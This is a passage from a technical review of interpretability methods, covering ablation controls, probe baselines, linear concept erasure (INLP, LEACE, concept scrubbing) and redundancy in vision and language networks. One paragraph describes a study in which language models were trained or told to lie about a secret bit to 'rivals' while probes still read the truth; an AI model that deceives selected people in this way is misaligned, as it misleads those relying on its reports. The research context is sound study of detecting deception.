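But deletions of equal size don't necessarily do equal damage. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that deleting four attention heads in the first layer of a language model reduced its accuracy on a test task from 84.3% to 15.1%, while accuracy was 84.7% after deleting four others in the same layer. The model's general error at predicting text rose from 1.706 to 1.823 without the first four heads and to 1.802 without the others. Since the two deletions did nearly equal damage to general performance, fragility alone can't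 explain the drop in task accuracy.

Random deletions can also have odd effects. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing the four control heads raised accuracy from 22.1% to 34.0% on a version of the task that differed from the training examples. A single control deletion can therefore be misleading, so experimenters need to make many and measure how widely the results vary. These tests measured the accuracy of the model's answers, so they don't show what a refitted probe would have found.

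### Untrained networks as a baseline

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, give a reason to test an untrained network. They showed an untrained AlexNet with random weights grey photographs of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. About 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (counting each location in a channel as a separate unit) responded significantly more to faces than to the other images.

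The researchers trained a classifier to tell faces from other images and tested it on new images. It did nearly as well with only the face-selective units as with the entire layer. But it did about as well with the units selective for other objects, and it failed only when limited to units with no preference.

Leaving units out of the classifier's input is equivalent to deleting them from the last layer, so this amounts to a deletion test on an untrained network. Faces remain decodable without the face units. Baek and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising with so few categories, since units tuned to chairs or flowers also respond to faces at a characteristic level. The same could happen in a trained network, and an experimenter who compared decoding accuracy only with chance might mistake it for evidence that part of a learned face circuit had survived.

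Training can make a property harder to read. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) measured how much information single units in VGG-16 carry about the part of the image they respond to. In the early layers, units in the trained network carried much more information about contrast than units in a random network. In the late layers, they carried less information about both contrast and edge orientation than units in a random network. The researchers conclude that the trained network first extracts these properties and later discards them.

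For such a property, the untrained baseline may be higher than the intact score. The denominator is then negative, and the result has no sensible meaning. (Muratore and colleagues measured units one at a time, so a probe that combines a whole layer might still score higher on the trained network.) Baek and colleagues found a similar reversal for faces. They trained a network on photographs after removing most classes that show faces, and it became worse at detecting faces than it had been with random weights.

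An untrained network also differs from a trained one in several ways at once. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) compared trained and random layers in nine convolutional networks. They trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the small patch of input that a layer had just processed, rather than to decode a label. Neither trained nor random layers gave better reconstructions across all architectures.

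They then gave random layers one property of the trained weights at a time. When they matched how often each channel was active, the decoder generally recovered less of the input than it did from an ordinary random layer. An untrained baseline may therefore look strong partly because more of its units are active. Matching the activity levels would make the comparison with the trained network fairer.

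### Checking the probe itself

A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can usually fit any labelling of a few thousand training images, even a random one. Therefore, only its accuracy on images outside the training set is evidence that the concept can be decoded.

Shuffled labels provide a check. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe a control task in which the researcher assigns labels at random and trains the same kind of probe on them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

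selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If the random labels are unrelated to the images, the probe should do no better than chance on new images. A higher score points to a fault, such as near-identical photographs with the same label appearing in both the training and test sets. In their noise experiment, Safaai and colleagues trained five probes on shuffled labels and plotted the highest average as a floor for the real scores.

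A more powerful probe could compute the concept itself, so Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest adequate probe, comparing its results with those from random representations, and repeating the runs on different splits of the data. They also warn that a low score does not prove the information is absent.

Spiridonov and colleagues tested how much the decoder's power mattered by adding nonlinear layers of increasing width. Wider decoders often recovered more of the input. But in 18 of 20 combinations of layer and network, the linear and the widest decoder agreed on whether the trained or the random layer was easier to invert. At least for reconstruction, the choice of decoder affects the absolute scores more than it affects which layer is easier to invert. A residual decodability test could likewise include a nonlinear probe, as long as the experimenter uses it on the intact, ablated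 and randomly damaged networks alike.

Unequal class sizes can also give a high score to a probe that has learned nothing. Suppose only 10% of the test images contain the concept. A probe that always answers "absent" is right 90% of the time. If the intact probe scored 0.95 and the experimenter enters 0.50 as chance, the formula gives 0.40 / 0.45, or 0.89. With the correct baseline of 0.90, it gives zero.

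The experimenter can avoid this by using equal numbers of images with and without the concept, or by measuring AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 however rare the concept is.

### Probes on damaged vision networks

No published experiment seems to delete a class's circuit from a vision network and report results for both a fixed and a refitted probe. The closest is *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which removed a large share of the weights throughout a vision transformer and then trained new probes on the remaining network.

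They took 5,000 images from 100 classes and recorded the hidden units of each block's per-token network as it processed the CLS token. For each class, they ranked the units by how well each one alone separated it from the other 99. They trained a linear classifier on the best few units, using half of the images, and tested it on the other half. They then swapped the halves. The results for the earlier blocks, averaged over classes, were:

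| Weights removed | AUROC, best single unit | Normalised score | AUROC, best eight units | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.782 | 1.00 | 0.884 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.759–0.766 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.880 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.702 | 0.72 | 0.857 | 0.93 |

The normalised scores use the formula above, with chance at 0.5. Removing 90% of the weights considerably weakened the best single unit's ability to identify the class, but eight units together kept most of theirs. In the later blocks, the AUROC for eight units fell only from 0.963 to 0.948.

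This is real evidence that class information can withstand heavy damage to a vision network, but it is weak evidence about circuits. Pruning is meant to remove the weights that matter least, while deleting a circuit targets those that matter most for one class. The researchers also ranked the units again in each pruned network, so the best eight units may not be the same ones as before pruning. Without a fixed probe, we can't tell whether the class information stayed in the same units or moved.

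*Dyslexify* (2025), another defence of CLIP against typographic attacks, which place misleading writing on an image, comes closer to deleting a circuit for a specific concept. The researchers trained two linear probes at every layer to find where information about the writing emerges. Attention layers appeared to add linearly decodable information to the CLS token, while the per-token networks removed or obscured it. The researchers therefore looked for the circuit among the attention heads. They deleted the chosen heads' contributions to the CLS token but left those to the patch tokens unchanged.

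The deletion could protect CLIP even if the written word remained decodable. A refitted probe on the patch tokens would probably still find the word, since the defence does not change their computations. Probing the final CLS token, which CLIP uses to match the image with a caption, would be more informative. If a fixed probe failed there and a refitted one succeeded, the word would still be present, but in a form that the fixed probe could not decode. If both probes failed there but still worked after equally many random heads were deleted, the chosen heads would be the main route by which a linearly decodable trace of the word reaches that token.

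## Erasing a concept from a layer

Concept erasure transforms a layer's activations so that no probe in a chosen family, almost always linear probes, can predict the concept, whichever units carried it. Deleting a circuit removes only particular components and leaves any trace of the concept elsewhere in the layer. Researchers can run the rest of the network on the transformed activations to see how its output changes. They can also apply erasure after deleting a circuit, to remove what the deletion left behind.

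### Why removing the probe's direction is not enough

Training a linear probe on a concept and projecting its weight vector out of the activations often fails to erase the concept. The projection disables that probe, but the concept stays readable because the probe's weights usually point in a different direction from the concept's effect on the layer.

Suppose that a layer has two units and that the concept raises the average activation of each by 1. The class-mean difference, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, is d = (1, 1). Both units also vary for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The best linear probe relies less on the noisier unit. It divides each unit's difference by that unit's variance, so its weights are proportional to

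w = (1/1, 1/4) = (1, 0.25)

Projecting w out of the activations changes the class-mean difference to

d − (d·w / w·w) w = (1, 1) − (1.25 / 1.0625)(1, 0.25) ≈ (−0.18, 0.71)

The old probe now gives every image the same score, but the two classes still differ, and a new probe can detect the difference. If the noise is normally distributed and the classes are equally common, the best probe classifies 71% of images correctly before the projection and 57% after it. Projecting out (1, 1) instead would have made the class means equal.

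The same mistake can be much larger in a real network. *Refit the Probe* and other recent work on language and sequence models found almost no loss of decodability. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed the directions estimated to carry the language of a text from four language models. With ten directions removed at selected layers, a fixed probe's accuracy fell to between 24.3% and 35.7% in three of the models but stayed at 94.6% in the fourth. Removing ten random directions left the fixed probe at 100%, so that probe did depend on the chosen directions. With the chosen directions removed, a refitted probe still scored above 99.7% at every depth and setting tested.

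### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

One remedy is to repeat the projection until new probes fail. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this method in 2020 as iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept on the layer's activations.
2. Project the probe's weight vector out of the activations. A probe for several classes has several weight vectors, and this step removes them all.
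3. Train a new probe on what is left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a new probe does no better than chance, or until the number of directions reaches a set limit.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to test whether a network relies on a concept. Their method, amnesic probing, has four steps:

1. Find a set of directions for the concept at one layer with INLP.
2. Run the network on new inputs and remove those directions from the layer's activations.
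3. Let the later layers continue as usual, and measure how much worse the network's answers become.
4. Do the same with an equal number of random directions, and compare the two losses.

INLP can remove far more than it needs to. In the two-unit example, the first round removes the direction (1, 0.25), and the second removes the one dimension that is left. This deletes the whole layer, although removing only the direction (1, 1) would have erased the concept.

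*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of INLP rounds does not measure how many dimensions a concept occupies, although some researchers have used it that way. Suppose S determines the label and N is unrelated noise. If one unit encodes S and another encodes N, INLP stops after one round. If the first unit instead encodes S + aN, for any nonzero a, the layer contains the same information and a linear probe predicts the label just as well. But the first probe now has weights proportional to (1, −a), and projecting them out leaves a mixture of S and N, so INLP needs a second round.

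Jin and colleagues also tried this on features from V-JEPA2, a model trained on video, with a label for whether a hand is touching an object. Reversibly mixing the features left the first probe's predictions unchanged but altered the later rounds of erasure. A large INLP count is therefore poor evidence that a concept is spread across many units.

### The condition for linear erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what an edit must do to stop every linear probe from recovering a concept. Let X be the layer's activations and Z the concept label, written as a list of k numbers, one per class, with a 1 for the image's class and 0 for the others.

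The activations are linearly guarded if no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This has to hold for every convex loss, meaning that the loss for an average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. The logistic loss, which researchers use to train most probes, is convex. Belrose and colleagues proved that three conditions are equivalent:

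- The activations are linearly guarded.
- Every class has the same mean activation vector.
- The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, which contains the covariance of each unit with each class label, is zero.

The last two are equivalent because of a simple identity. For unit i and class j,

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

Every class has some probability of occurring, so the covariance is zero exactly when the unit's average for that class equals its overall average.

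Equal means also guarantee that linear probes fail. A linear probe's average score for a class is the score it would give to that class's mean activation vector, so equal means give equal average scores. Because the loss is convex, replacing each image's score with this common average cannot increase the expected loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small weight in the right direction to the best constant guess lowers the logistic loss, so the activations are not guarded.

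An edit of the form r(x) = Ax + b changes the cross-covariance from Σ_XZ to AΣ_XZ. It therefore erases the concept from every linear probe if and only if

AΣ_XZ = 0

With two classes, Σ_XZ points along the class-mean difference, which is (1, 1) in the example. Projecting out the probe's weight vector, (1, 0.25), fails because it leaves part of that difference.

### The LEACE formula

Many edits meet this condition, including one that sets every activation to zero. Belrose and colleagues looked for the edit that changes the activations least, and called it least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE:

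r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The symbols are:

- **x** is the layer's activation vector for one image, and **μ** is the average of these vectors over all images.
- **W** is the whitening matrix, the pseudoinverse of the square root of the activations' covariance matrix. Multiplying by W rescales and mixes the units so that the results are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.
- **P** is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, the whitened directions that correlate with the concept.
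- **W⁺** is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening.

The formula centres the activations, whitens them, picks out the part that correlates with the concept, converts that part back to the original units and subtracts it. It meets the condition above because P leaves WΣ_XZ unchanged, so the subtracted part has the same covariance with the concept as the original activations. The activations that remain therefore have zero covariance with the concept.

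For the two-unit example with equally common classes, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [0.8(x₁ − μ₁) + 0.2(x₂ − μ₂)] · (1, 1)

The weights 0.8 and 0.2 are the probe's weights (1, 0.25), rescaled. LEACE uses the probe's direction, which gives the least noisy estimate of how strongly the concept is present. It then subtracts this estimate along (1, 1), the direction in which the concept moves the activations. An ordinary projection along (1, 1) also erases the concept, but it weights the two units equally and so removes more of the second unit's noise. The average squared change is 3.0 for the ordinary projection and 2.1 for LEACE.

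Whitening also explains why no other linear edit can erase the concept with a smaller change. Each unit's activation is a weighted sum of whitened components. To erase the concept, an edit must drop the components that correlate with it, but it can leave the others unchanged. Since the components are uncorrelated, any further alteration adds to the squared change. This argument applies to each unit separately, so LEACE remains the smallest edit even if the measure of change weights some units more than others.

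Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE and INLP by repeating an amnesic probing experiment on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. LEACE erased 18 parts of speech from a layer by removing 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a new probe still did better than always guessing the most common class. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. An experimenter using only INLP would have reached a different conclusion about where BERT relies on parts of speech, and much of the damage behind that conclusion may have been unrelated to parts of speech.

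### Concept scrubbing

A network can derive a concept again after it is erased from one layer, as AION-1 did within a single attention step. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. They fit LEACE to the first layer's activations, apply it, and pass the edited activations to the next layer. They then fit a new eraser to that layer's output and repeat the process through the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the intact network in advance could fail, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers compute.

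Scrubbing parts of speech from the input to every block of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one of seven language models tested, raised its text-prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69. Another eraser, SAL, which also guarantees linear guardedness but does not adjust for correlations between units, raised it to 3.24. Both methods erased the same linear information, so SAL's extra damage must come from something else it removed or disturbed.

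Even LEACE may disrupt more than the target concept. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, scrubbing raised the error from 0.64 to 3.57, worse than the 2.66 obtainable from word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should still be able to use word frequencies. Scrubbing probably gave later blocks inputs unlike those in training, much as zeroing the registers did in DINOv3.

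### Single directions and whole subspaces in sequence models

The most direct comparison of single-direction deletion with fuller erasure is in *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), which studied sequence models, not vision networks. Jiang trained five kinds of small network on three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones so far (parity), tracking the order of three items as they are swapped, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. The networks had four layers of 128 units, and Jiang trained each one four times from different random starting points.

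Deleting the probe's direction did not remove the concept. A refitted probe for bracket depth in the first layer of a transformer still scored 1.000. In the last layer of Mamba, a network that updates a running state instead of using attention, a refitted probe for parity scored 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the deletion. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, the refitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original. Deleting all of a multi-class probe's weight vectors at once made no difference either.

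Deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy on brackets by close to a third, but the loss on the other two tasks was never more than 4.9%. Jiang argues that neither result shows whether the network needed the concept, since the concept was still present in both cases. A large loss shows only that the network was sensitive to the deleted direction.

Jiang then removed directions with INLP, up to 100 in the small networks, and measured the relative loss, the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that disappeared. On parity and the ordering task, the loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten network-task combinations, so concepts that had looked unimportant now seemed essential. Removing as many random directions caused a loss of at most 0.039. The exception was Mamba on parity, with an average loss of 0.46 that varied widely between training runs. In one run, removing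 23 directions lowered a new probe's score to 0.514, close to chance (0.5), yet the network solved the task as well as before. Its performance evidently did not depend on parity being linearly readable at that layer.

The same procedure on two pretrained models, with up to 256 of their 768 dimensions removed, gave these averages:

| Task and model | Probe before | Probe after | Chance | Relative loss, INLP | Relative loss, random |
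|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Brackets, Pythia-160M | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Brackets, Mamba-130M | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

On parity, the erasure removed 0.71 and 0.89 of the models' accuracy above chance, while erasing random directions removed less than 0.03. New probes fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 pretrained networks, so the erasure was incomplete, and Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure. The comparison with random directions is weaker on brackets, because removing a random third of the layer already seriously damaged Pythia.

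The parity figures may not be lower bounds on the importance of parity itself. Parity has only two values, so by the result of Belrose and colleagues, removing a single well-chosen direction is enough to prevent any linear probe from detecting it. INLP removed an average of 140 directions in Pythia and 255 in Mamba. It chose each direction because that direction helped to predict parity, so the set probably also includes features that merely accompany parity, which random directions would mostly miss. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would show how much of the loss remains when only one direction is removed.

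Jiang also found that the layer where a concept is easiest to read can differ from the layer where deleting it does the most damage. A probe for bracket depth in Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7, with a drop of 30.2 percentage points. In the pretrained Mamba model, the probe's direction for parity carried no more variance than a random one, so deleting it could hardly have had an effect. Before interpreting a deletion that does nothing, an experimenter should check that the direction was active.

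A refitted probe's results also depend on its training examples. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave language models a secret bit and trained or told them to report it truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. In one Llama model, projecting out the direction that separates the two possible answers and refitting the probe changed its AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.997. Changing the training examples had a much larger effect in a Gemma model that always lied to rivals. A probe for the bit trained only on prompts from allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on prompts from rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the first probe could have learned to read the answer, which is reversed for rivals. The second probe had about twice as many training examples,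 but its score shows that the bit was still present in the activations. A below-chance score from a refitted probe is therefore not evidence that an erasure worked.

### Linear erasure on image embeddings

The largest test on images is in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied LEACE to the embeddings, or final feature vectors, of four vision models: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learns from images and text) and MAE (which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image). The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 faces labeled yes or no for attributes such as smiling. The researchers erased an attribute, trained new probes to detect it, and averaged the results over 85 pairs, each with one attribute to erase and one to preserve.

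A linear probe trained and tested on the images used to fit the eraser had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in every case. The mathematics guarantees this result, even if the erasure fails completely on other photographs. On photographs of new people, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model. The eraser equalises the class means of its own sample, and these differ slightly from the means of any other sample. The error shrinks as the number of images grows relative to the number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues' erasure of spatial extent in AION-1 held almost perfectly even on galaxies not used to fit the eraser.

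A small neural network, used as a nonlinear probe, could still detect the erased attribute in the embeddings of the new faces, with an AUROC between 0.863 and 0.903. LEACE had removed nearly everything that a linear probe could use, but later layers of a vision network are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use what remains.

For example, suppose a single unit's activation is 0 when the concept is absent and either 2 or −2, equally often, when it is present. The average is 0 in both cases, so the concept is linearly guarded and LEACE would not change the activation. But the squared activation is 0 when the concept is absent and 4 when it is present, so the concept can still be decoded without error.

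Guardedness concerns the loss of linear probes, so a linear rule that doesn't minimize this loss can still be right more often than chance. For the same unit, predicting "present" whenever the activation exceeds 1 is right 75% of the time if the classes are equally common. Training with a convex loss would never produce this rule, because a constant guess has a lower loss.

Erasing a concept so that nonlinear probes also fail to recover it is much harder. Belrose and colleagues report that erasers designed against one type of nonlinear classifier did not generalise well to others. They conjecture that no practical method can defeat all nonlinear probes without damaging the representation, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a network could encode the concept in a way that makes finding it as hard as breaking a cipher.

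### Damage to correlated concepts

Erasing one concept can damage another that tends to occur with it. In AION-1, erasing spatial extent lowered the R² of a redshift probe by 0.105 at the same point in the network.

He and colleagues analysed this problem in chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The aim was to erase the concept of a chest tube while preserving the detection of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with such a tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

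A linear score that rises by 1 when a pneumothorax is present and is unaffected by tubes averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal, so the score has to fall by 0.77 for images with a tube relative to those without. A patient with both a pneumothorax and a tube then scores only 0.23 higher than a patient with neither.

The measured damage fits this account. With embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, LEACE lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. About 73% of the loss came from comparisons between patients with and without a tube. The AUROC of a small neural network fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information about pneumothorax remained in a nonlinear form. Tubes also remained partly detectable after the erasure, with the AUROC among patients with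 the same diagnosis falling from 0.870 to 0.771.

He and colleagues then removed only the differences between tube and no-tube images within each diagnosis. This raised the linear probe's score for pneumothorax back to 0.865, and tubes were about as hard to detect within a diagnosis as they had been after LEACE (0.767). However, an observer can still infer the presence of a tube from the diagnosis. Neither version is correct in general, so an experimenter has to decide whether to remove the statistical link between two concepts as well.

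Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found worse damage in ResNet-50. They used Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, and erased the background from the network's final features. They then trained a classifier to predict the type of bird and measured its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This accuracy was 56.5% without erasure, 27.9% after INLP and 13.7% after LEACE.

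A score of 13.7% is far worse than guessing between two kinds of bird. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations as a whole, but this does not guarantee the smallest change to the features used for another task. A nonlinear method from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which is designed to match the whole distribution of activations between classes rather than only their averages, also scored 13.7%. The score rose to 74.5% when Pont and Garth transformed the features to separate bird from background as far as possible before applying LEACE, so removing the background did not have to cause the earlier loss.

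A drop in accuracy after erasing a concept does not prove that a vision network relied on that concept. If erasing "water" makes a network fail on waterbirds, the network may have relied on water, or the erasure may have damaged its features for the bird. Erasing the same number of random directions is a poor control for the second possibility, because random directions are unlikely to overlap with the bird's features as much as the water directions do.

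### How many dimensions an erasure takes

LEACE removes as many dimensions as the rank of Σ_XZ, which is the number of independent directions in which the class means differ. With k classes, this is at most k − 1, because the label entries for each image always add up to 1. Erasing a yes-or-no attribute removes one dimension, and erasing 18 parts of speech removes up to 17.

Erasing all the labels of a large image classifier can leave nothing. With 1,000 classes, the class means can differ in up to 999 independent directions, but a standard vision transformer has only 768 dimensions in its residual stream. If the means differ in all 768, then P keeps every whitened direction and the formula becomes

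r(x) = x − (x − μ) = μ

Giving every image the same activation vector at a layer erases the class along with everything else about the image, so no probe can read any of it from that layer. The later layers also receive the same input for every image, so if the network then fails, we can't tell from its failure how it uses classes.

Exact linear erasure removes weakly correlated directions as well as strongly correlated ones. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) give an example with four features, each paired with one of a second set of measurements. The features' correlations with their measurements are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The goal is to remove the first two features and keep the last two, but the cross-covariance has rank four, so exact linear erasure removes all four. They propose removing only the directions whose correlation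 exceeds a threshold. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the first two features and keeps the others. The result is not linearly guarded, because the two remaining features still weakly predict their measurements.

To test a single class, the experimenter can erase the distinction between that class and all the others, such as "zebra" against "not zebra". This removes only one of 768 dimensions. However, a probe trained only on zebras and horses can still tell them apart, because the erasure makes the average activations for zebra images match the average for all other images combined, but not the average for horse images.

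A 1,000-way linear classifier could still recognise zebras after that class is erased. It gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. If the other classes lie in different directions around the overall average and zebras lie near that average, the classifier can pick "zebra" whenever no other score is high. The network's own final layer is a classifier of this kind. The experimenter should therefore refit both a yes-or-no probe and a probe for all the classes after erasing one class, since the first can fall to chance while the second still identifies the class.

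## Information spread across units and image positions

After a circuit is deleted, what a refitted probe can still decode depends on how many other units carry the concept and in what form. Concept erasure, by contrast, works the same way however a layer's units share the concept. Researchers call a representation distributed when many units each carry part or all of the information, but distributed codes vary greatly in how damage affects them.

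### Copies, fragments and weak signals

Let y again be a concept's label, +1 or −1. An experimenter deletes a fraction p of a layer's units at random and refits the probe.

In a repetition code, several units each store y in full. With five copies, the probe can recover y without any loss unless the deletion removes all five, which happens with probability p⁵.

In a code made of complementary fragments, the units are useful for decoding only together. For example, one unit could store y + n and another n, where y is the concept and n is strong noise unrelated to it. A linear probe recovers y exactly by subtracting the second unit from the first, but either unit alone is nearly useless. With five such fragments, decoding still works only if none is deleted, which has probability (1 − p)⁵ when each is deleted independently with probability p.

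In a code of weak signals, each unit is only slightly more active when the concept is present, and the probe adds up the activity of many units. Suppose that 400 units each store 0.1y plus independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. A probe on one unit is right 54% of the time. Adding up m units multiplies the signal by m but the noise by only √m, so the accuracy is Φ(0.1√m), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

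The average accuracy over many random deletions, with guessing at 50%, would be:

| Share of units deleted | Five copies | Five fragments | 400 weak signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 97.7% |
| 10% | 100% | 79.5% | 97.1% |
| 50% | 98.4% | 51.6% | 92.1% |
| 90% | 70.5% | 50.0% | 73.6% |
| 99% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 57.9% |

Deleting 90% of the units leaves the layer with copies and the layer with weak signals with similar average decoding accuracy. In each individual deletion, though, the layer with five copies gives either 100% or 50%, depending on whether a copy survived, while the layer with weak signals gives about 74% every time. Testing single units also distinguishes the two layers, since one copy is enough for perfect decoding.

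A circuit search does not choose units at random, which matters most when several units carry copies of the same information. If the search finds all five copies, deleting those five units removes the concept completely, whereas deleting any five of the 400 weak signals would make almost no difference.

### Diffused redundancy

An early sign that classes can remain separable after random units are deleted came from small networks. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues deleted 10% to 50% of the units in a layer and found that small deletions barely changed accuracy, while larger ones reduced it more. In a network that recognises handwritten Japanese characters, ablating the first layer lowered accuracy on one class by 30.9 points, but the classes remained about as well separated in every layer except the output. The researchers judged separation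 by whether an image's nearest neighbours on a two-dimensional map of the activations belonged to the same class. Such a map can distort distances, and they did not train a probe.

In 2023, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues named this phenomenon and defined a measure of it in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and picked random units from the layer just before the final classifier. They trained a linear probe on those units to classify a different set of pictures. The probe read the units directly, so there were no later layers that could have derived the classes again.

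Their measure is the share of randomly chosen units that an experimenter can discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy:

DR = 1 − f/N

Here N is the number of units in the layer, and f is the smallest number of random units that reaches the 90% mark on average. Three of the networks they tested gave these figures:

| Network | Units | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
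|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 (a small vision transformer) | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A figure of 0.90 means that a random tenth of the layer is enough, which is about 205 units in ResNet-50. A different random tenth would do about as well, so the other 90% also carry information. On Flowers, the same network needs about 1,640 units, so redundancy depends on the probe's task as well as on the layer.

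Results varied little between random subsets of the same size, but the probe needed a couple of hundred units. These findings fit many weak, overlapping signals better than a few copies of the information or a full copy in every unit. Nanda and colleagues also compared random units with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Once a subset exceeded about 20% of the layer, a probe on k random units did about as well as a probe on the top k components. Most of the useful variation therefore seems to lie along relatively few directions to which many units contribute.

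The redundancy also depends on the layer's width. It gradually disappeared in versions of ResNet-50 trained with narrower final layers, and when the layer had only eight units, about 90% of them were needed. Surprisingly, dropout had almost no effect on the redundancy, although it silences random units during training and should encourage a network to spread information.

When discarding units did reduce accuracy, most of the loss was in a few classes. Average accuracy can therefore stay high even when the class a circuit study is about can no longer be decoded.

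Nanda and colleagues focused on the last layer before the classifier. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) examined how redundancy changes with depth in three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100. The researchers measured how well the other channels in a layer could predict each channel. Near the input, one near-duplicate was often enough to predict a channel, while deeper layers more often required a group. The researchers also measured how much more a pair of channels revealed about the answer than the better channel did alone. Relative to the information the two channels shared, this gain was most prominent in the middle layers. They suggest that information there is distributed synergistically, as in a code made of fragments. But two weak signals that simply add up also reveal more together than either does alone, so the measure cannot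 distinguish the two kinds of code.

### One unit or eight

The sparse probes in *Sparse but Not Simpler* test more directly whether units hold full copies of the same signal. In the earlier blocks of the unpruned network, using the best eight units instead of the best one raised the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.884. If each unit held a copy of the same signal, noise included, eight would do no better than one. If the eight units gave independent, normally distributed signals, all as strong as the best, the AUROC would be about 0.986. The measured AUROC is between these two values, so the units' signals overlap, the lower-ranked units are weaker, or both.

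These probes tested whether pruning makes a network spread information about each class over more units. The paper found no sign of this with up to 70% of the weights removed.

Class information survived pruning well, but the pruned networks' own answers were easier to disrupt. *Sparse but Not Simpler* also replaced a random 10% of each network's nodes (single activations, or whole queries, keys or values in an attention head) with their average values. The unpruned network kept 76% of its accuracy, networks with 70% of their weights pruned kept 50% to 55%, and those with 90% pruned kept only 1% or 2%. The probes measured class information only before this ablation, so we don't know how much survived the ablation.

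In the same paper, reading a class also takes much less of the network than producing an answer. Eight units in one block are enough to read a class fairly well, but the circuits that reproduced the unpruned network's decisions about a class contained an average of 15.0% of that network's nodes, or more than 11,000 of 74,160. According to the paper, its method of trimming circuits overstates their absolute size, but even half that count would be thousands of nodes.

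### The same image factor in separate blocks of channels

Two random subsets of a layer's units can overlap, and both may get their information from the units they share. Shu (2026) avoided this overlap in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* by dividing each layer's channels in advance into four blocks that shared no channels.

Shu blended a faint texture into only the background of 1,024 bird photographs and recorded how the activations changed. Shu then subtracted the average change for that texture, which left the part specific to each photograph, and estimated this part along 16 directions, once from a single block and once from the other three. If separate blocks carry the same information, the two estimates should agree better when they come from the same photograph than when they come from different photographs with the same texture.

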